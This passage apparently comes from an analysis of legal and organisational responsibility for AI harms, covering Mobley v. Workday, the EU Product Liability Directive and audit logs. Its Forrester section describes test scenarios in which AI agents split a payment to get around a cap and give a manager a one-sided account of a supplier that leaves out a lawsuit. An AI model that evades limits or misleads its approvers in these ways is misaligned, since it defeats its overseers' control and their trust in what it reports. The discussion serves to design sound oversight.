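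Loosening the cut-off alone removes 6 points of the gap, and correcting the model alone removes 7. The total of 13 is more than the whole gap because each cause makes the other worse. The vendor can therefore truthfully claim that a looser cut-off would have prevented most of the harm, and the employer can claim the same about a better model.

The test explains the gap but doesn't determine each company's share of the blame, which a contract or a court has to set. The companies would also have to cooperate to run the test, since the employer has the applications and only the vendor can correct its model. *Auditable Agents* recognises that when several components produce an outcome together, a single chain of handovers isn't enough, and the auditor has to reconstruct how the components interacted.

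### Mobley v. Workday

A federal court in California is considering how far a supplier of hiring software is responsible for discrimination against job applicants. In February 2023, Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, sued Workday rather than the employers that had rejected him. Many employers use Workday's software to collect and process job applications. Mobley says he applied for more than 100 jobs through it and was rejected every time. He and the plaintiffs who joined him later allege that Workday's AI tools put applicants at a disadvantage because of race, age, disability or sex.

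American employment discrimination law mainly binds employers, so the plaintiffs needed a legal theory that also covers a supplier. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's case summary, *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*, reports that in July 2024 the court rejected the theory that Workday is an employment agency and dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination. The court let the claims of disparate impact proceed. These claims allege that a practice disadvantages a protected group, whether or not anyone intended it.

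The surviving theory treats Workday as employers' legal agent because they delegated part of their own work to it. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025) restates the reasoning that Workday's software takes part in hiring decisions because employers allegedly let it recommend some candidates and reject others. But if an employer chose all the criteria itself, the software would be no different from a spreadsheet used to sort applicants by age, and Workday would not be liable as an agent.

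By this reasoning, a vendor that only ran the employer's rule about career breaks wouldn't be liable as its agent, but a vendor whose model favoured group A could be. The case with two causes falls between these two. The court has not decided how much of any disparity came from Workday's algorithms and how much from employers' preferences.

To prove disparate impact, plaintiffs have to show a significant disparity, identify the practice responsible and show that it caused the disparity. They don't have to identify the training document or reward that made a tool biased. In the hiring example, plaintiffs could use the employer's log to establish the 8-point gap and paired tests to help show that the assistant caused it, without access to the training data.

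If the plaintiffs want only an order to stop the practice, they also don't have to show that they would have got a job. The court treats having to compete on unequal terms as an injury in itself, provided the applicant intends to apply again. Claims for money may require individual proof. If the same approach applied to the hiring assistant, members of group B could ask a court to stop its use even though nobody can tell which 80 of them lost interviews, but compensating the right 80 would be much harder.

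### What the court has and hasn't decided

In May 2025, the court allowed applicants aged 40 and over to receive notice of the age claim and join it. This was a preliminary step with a low standard of proof. Workday had objected that employers rejected 1.1 billion applications through its software in the relevant period, so the notice could reach hundreds of millions of people. The court replied that allegedly widespread discrimination was no reason to withhold notice.

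In March 2026, the court rejected Workday's argument that job applicants can't bring disparate-impact claims under the federal age discrimination law, as Bussing explains in *What the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday*. Two federal appeals courts elsewhere have held that applicants can't bring such claims, HR Dive reports, so a later appeal could still change the result. The judge refused to let Workday appeal the point immediately, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*.

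In June 2026, the court allowed claims under California law to continue. Maatman, Brown and Underwood report in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion* that under this law an agent is liable for its own conduct, so Workday's liability doesn't depend on whether its customers are liable. The court also kept a disability claim alleging that such tools can detect illness indirectly, from medical leave or patterns that suggest treatment. An employer's rule about career breaks could have a similar effect.

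Under an April 2025 executive order, federal agencies must give disparate-impact claims low priority, according to Chang (2026). The order didn't repeal the statutes, and private plaintiffs can still sue, which makes their access to evidence more important.

No court has yet found that Workday's tools discriminated against anyone, or that Workday in fact acted as the employers' agent. In September 2026, the plaintiffs asked for class status on their claims of age, sex, disability and race discrimination (Hoff, *Workers Look To Lock In Sweeping Workday AI Bias Class*, 2026). On 10 November, Workday opposed that request and asked the court to break up the age group, which more than 15,000 people had joined. The court will hear both matters on 9 March 2027, according to *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (Bot Mutiny, 2026).

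### Missing evidence in the Workday case

Applicants ordinarily learn only that they were rejected. Workday hosts their data, but its contracts forbid it to look at confidential personal data without a court order. It can tell which customers have switched on its AI features and, with a customer's consent, can find the score that one feature gave an applicant.

A court cannot make a company hand over records that were never created. In 2025, the court hearing the age claim against Workday expected that graduation years could often stand in for applicants' ages. Workday now argues that the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age because the data the plaintiffs obtained doesn't include it. It adds that the expert declined to give an opinion on what caused any disparity. If Workday is right, the age claim lacks the data needed to test it, as an audit of approvals would if the records had no approval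 field.

Workday also makes a weaker argument, based on the plaintiffs' own account. Bot Mutiny reports that they described the same results, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had enabled one of the disputed features and from nearly 500 that hadn't. But most applications to any employer end in rejection or silence. A tool could widen the gap in selection rates between older and younger applicants without changing what a typical rejected applicant experiences, so those rates are the useful comparison.

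According to Duane Morris' *The Class Action Weekly Wire*, the plaintiffs contend that Workday's tools rely on past hiring data and apply common screening logic across employers. Workday replies that two companies built the three disputed features, trained them on different data and left each customer to configure them. Evidence about how the tools were trained could therefore affect whether millions of applicants can sue together, though a single applicant may not need it to prove disparate impact.

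### The EU's Product Liability Directive

European law deals more directly with evidence that only a developer holds, but for a narrower set of harms. *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) lets people claim compensation for damage from defective products, including software, without proving that the manufacturer was careless. It covers products that reach the market or enter service after 9 December 2026, according to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*. Older products stay under the previous rules. Member states must put the directive into national law by the same date.

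A claimant still has to prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them. Mondaq's *Defective by design* points out that manufacturers usually know far more about their products than the people those products injure. The directive therefore requires a defendant to disclose relevant evidence once the claimant presents enough facts to make the claim plausible. Courts limit disclosure to what is necessary and proportionate, and can protect trade secrets.

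In some situations the court also presumes part of the claimant's case:

| Situation | What the court presumes |
|---|---|
| The defendant fails to disclose relevant evidence that it has to disclose | Defect |
| The product broke mandatory safety rules meant to prevent this kind of damage | Defect |
| An obvious malfunction in normal use caused the damage | Defect |
| The product is defective and the damage is typical of that defect | Causal link |
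| Even after disclosure, technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, and the claimant shows that a defect or causal link is likely | Defect, causal link or both |

The defendant can rebut any of these presumptions with evidence of its own.

Suppose an AI system recommends insulin doses, and its developer trained it on too few patients from one group. A patient in that group receives far too much insulin and ends up in hospital. The hospital's log contains the blood sugar readings and the dose but not the training data. If the patient presents a plausible claim, perhaps with evidence of similar errors, the court can order the developer to disclose its data records and test results. If the developer refuses, the court presumes that the system is defective.

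The developer might instead hand over millions of records that the patient's experts can't interpret. The patient can then rely on the presumption for complex cases and show only that a defect was likely. To defend itself, the developer would have to produce convincing evidence about its own system. The court could order it to pay even if no one had established which records caused the error.

Under the directive, if two manufacturers are liable for the same damage, such as a vendor and the developer of the model inside its product, the patient can recover the full amount from either. The two companies can dispute their shares afterwards. A manufacturer owes the patient no less if a hospital's mistake contributed to the damage.

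The directive does much less for the people the hiring assistant harmed. It covers death, personal injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, and the loss or corruption of data not used for work. Under its recitals, discrimination and privacy infringements do not trigger liability by themselves. A lost interview or a leaked medical note would not be enough for a claim, although an applicant who developed a diagnosed illness as a result might have one.

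Rejected applicants in the EU have to rely mainly on equality law. If they establish facts that suggest discrimination, the employer has to prove that it didn't discriminate. In *Meister* (2012), the EU's Court of Justice held that a rejected applicant had no right to learn whether the employer had hired someone else, but that a refusal to disclose any information could count as evidence of discrimination. These rules push the employer to produce evidence, but it may have no more access to the model's training than the applicant does. An employer that wants to defend itself with evidence about training should secure a right to that evidence in its contract with the vendor, along with a term on who pays.

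### The case for responsibility at the point of use

Kaptein and colleagues argue that rules about sequences of actions must be enforced while an agent runs, because nobody knows the sequence beforehand. Their argument is convincing for the leaked medical note, because the model's developer couldn't have known which of this employer's files were confidential or which addresses were outside the company.

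Tsai similarly argues that many programming failures come from missing limits on the task, not from a badly trained model. In one scenario, a model asked to change a login system writes code that works but is insecure. A detailed specification improves the code's structure, but the security faults persist until someone explicitly bans them. The scenarios are illustrations, not experiments, and Tsai doesn't discuss enforcement. They also depend on bans that someone can check in a single piece of code, such as a ban on writing passwords into it, and a rule like "Do not be biased" can't be checked that way.

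In *AI safety is not a model property*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) make the broadest case for putting defences mainly outside the model, where there is more context. A model asked to write a persuasive email often can't tell whether the request comes from a marketer or a fraudster. The argument also applies in part to bias. The same model can produce a large gap between groups under one employer's prompt and none under another's, so no developer can certify it as fair for every use.

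A biased model carries its bias to every employer that uses it, and the smaller ones have too few applicants to detect it reliably. If 50 small employers use the same assistant, it makes more sense for the vendor to test it once on thousands of CVs than for each employer to try to find the problem alone. Each employer would still have to check its own prompt and selection rule.

### Governing everything except the agent

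Forrester's *Does Your ‘Agent Governance’ End Up Governing Everything But The Agent Itself?* warns that most companies control an agent's credentials, tool calls and approvals but not the agent itself. A customer using another company's agent may receive a list of what it can do and some claims about how it behaves, but no evidence of how it produces that behaviour.

In one of the five proposed tests, a company caps each payment at $1,000, and an agent makes a $5,000 payment in five parts. In another, an agent opens 200 customer records one at a time and compiles them into a database that no employee may export. In a third, five agents each contact the same customer once on a day when company policy allows one contact in total.

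Kaptein and colleagues have a good reply to these three because their gate can use an agent's earlier steps and a record shared across agents. It could add up the payments, count the records or check whether another agent had already contacted the customer. For the split payment, Forrester describes a simple fix of this kind that allows only one payment process per invoice. None of these controls needs access to the agent's reasoning.

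The remaining two tests are harder for a gate. An agent asked to find the cheapest suitable hosting service recommends one because it is quicker to set up, even though it costs 40% more. Another agent asks a manager to approve a supplier and mentions its low price and fast delivery, but not its pending lawsuit or failed quality audit. Every action in both cases is permitted, and in the second the log correctly records that the manager approved.

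Forrester suggests that agents that don't submit their plans to an outside check could receive a lower trust rating and tighter restrictions. That would give vendors a reason to be more open, but it wouldn't expose bias from training. The hiring assistant's plan might be to read every application, score it and invite the strongest candidates, which is what the employer asked for.

### The moral crumple zone

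If the supplier turns out to be a bad choice, the manager who approved it is likely to get the blame. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, describes how responsibility for a failure can fall on a person who had little control over an automated system. Elish compares this person to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. The nearest human absorbs the blame, which protects the technology and the organisations behind it.

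One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A valve had stuck open, but a light on the control panel led the operators to believe it was closed. The light showed only that the system had sent the signal to close. The operators made mistakes while working with misleading information from equipment that other people had designed.

A detailed log can make this problem worse. The hiring log may record that recruiter 17 approved a rejection at 10:02, but not who chose the training data or decided how many approvals a recruiter should handle in an hour. An investigator who looks only at the log will find the recruiter first. Elish writes mainly about individual operators, but something similar can happen to a whole company if its name is on the rejection letter and a vendor controls the assistant's behaviour.

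Workday's defence that recruiters and hiring managers make the decisions could be correct. If recruiters ignored the scores, the scores didn't cause the rejections. Logs could help test this by showing how often recruiters departed from a recommendation, and whether similar applicants did worse when a recruiter had seen a low score.

It would also be a mistake to shift all the blame away from people at the point of use, because some of them can prevent harm and should have a reason to try. A fair test is whether the person had the information, time and authority to act. For example, a recruiter who clicked "allow" with the email containing the medical note on screen could have prevented the leak. But a recruiter who approved 30 rejections, each with a plausible reason, could not have discovered an 8-point gap across 2,000 applicants, although the manager who received the monthly totals could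 have.
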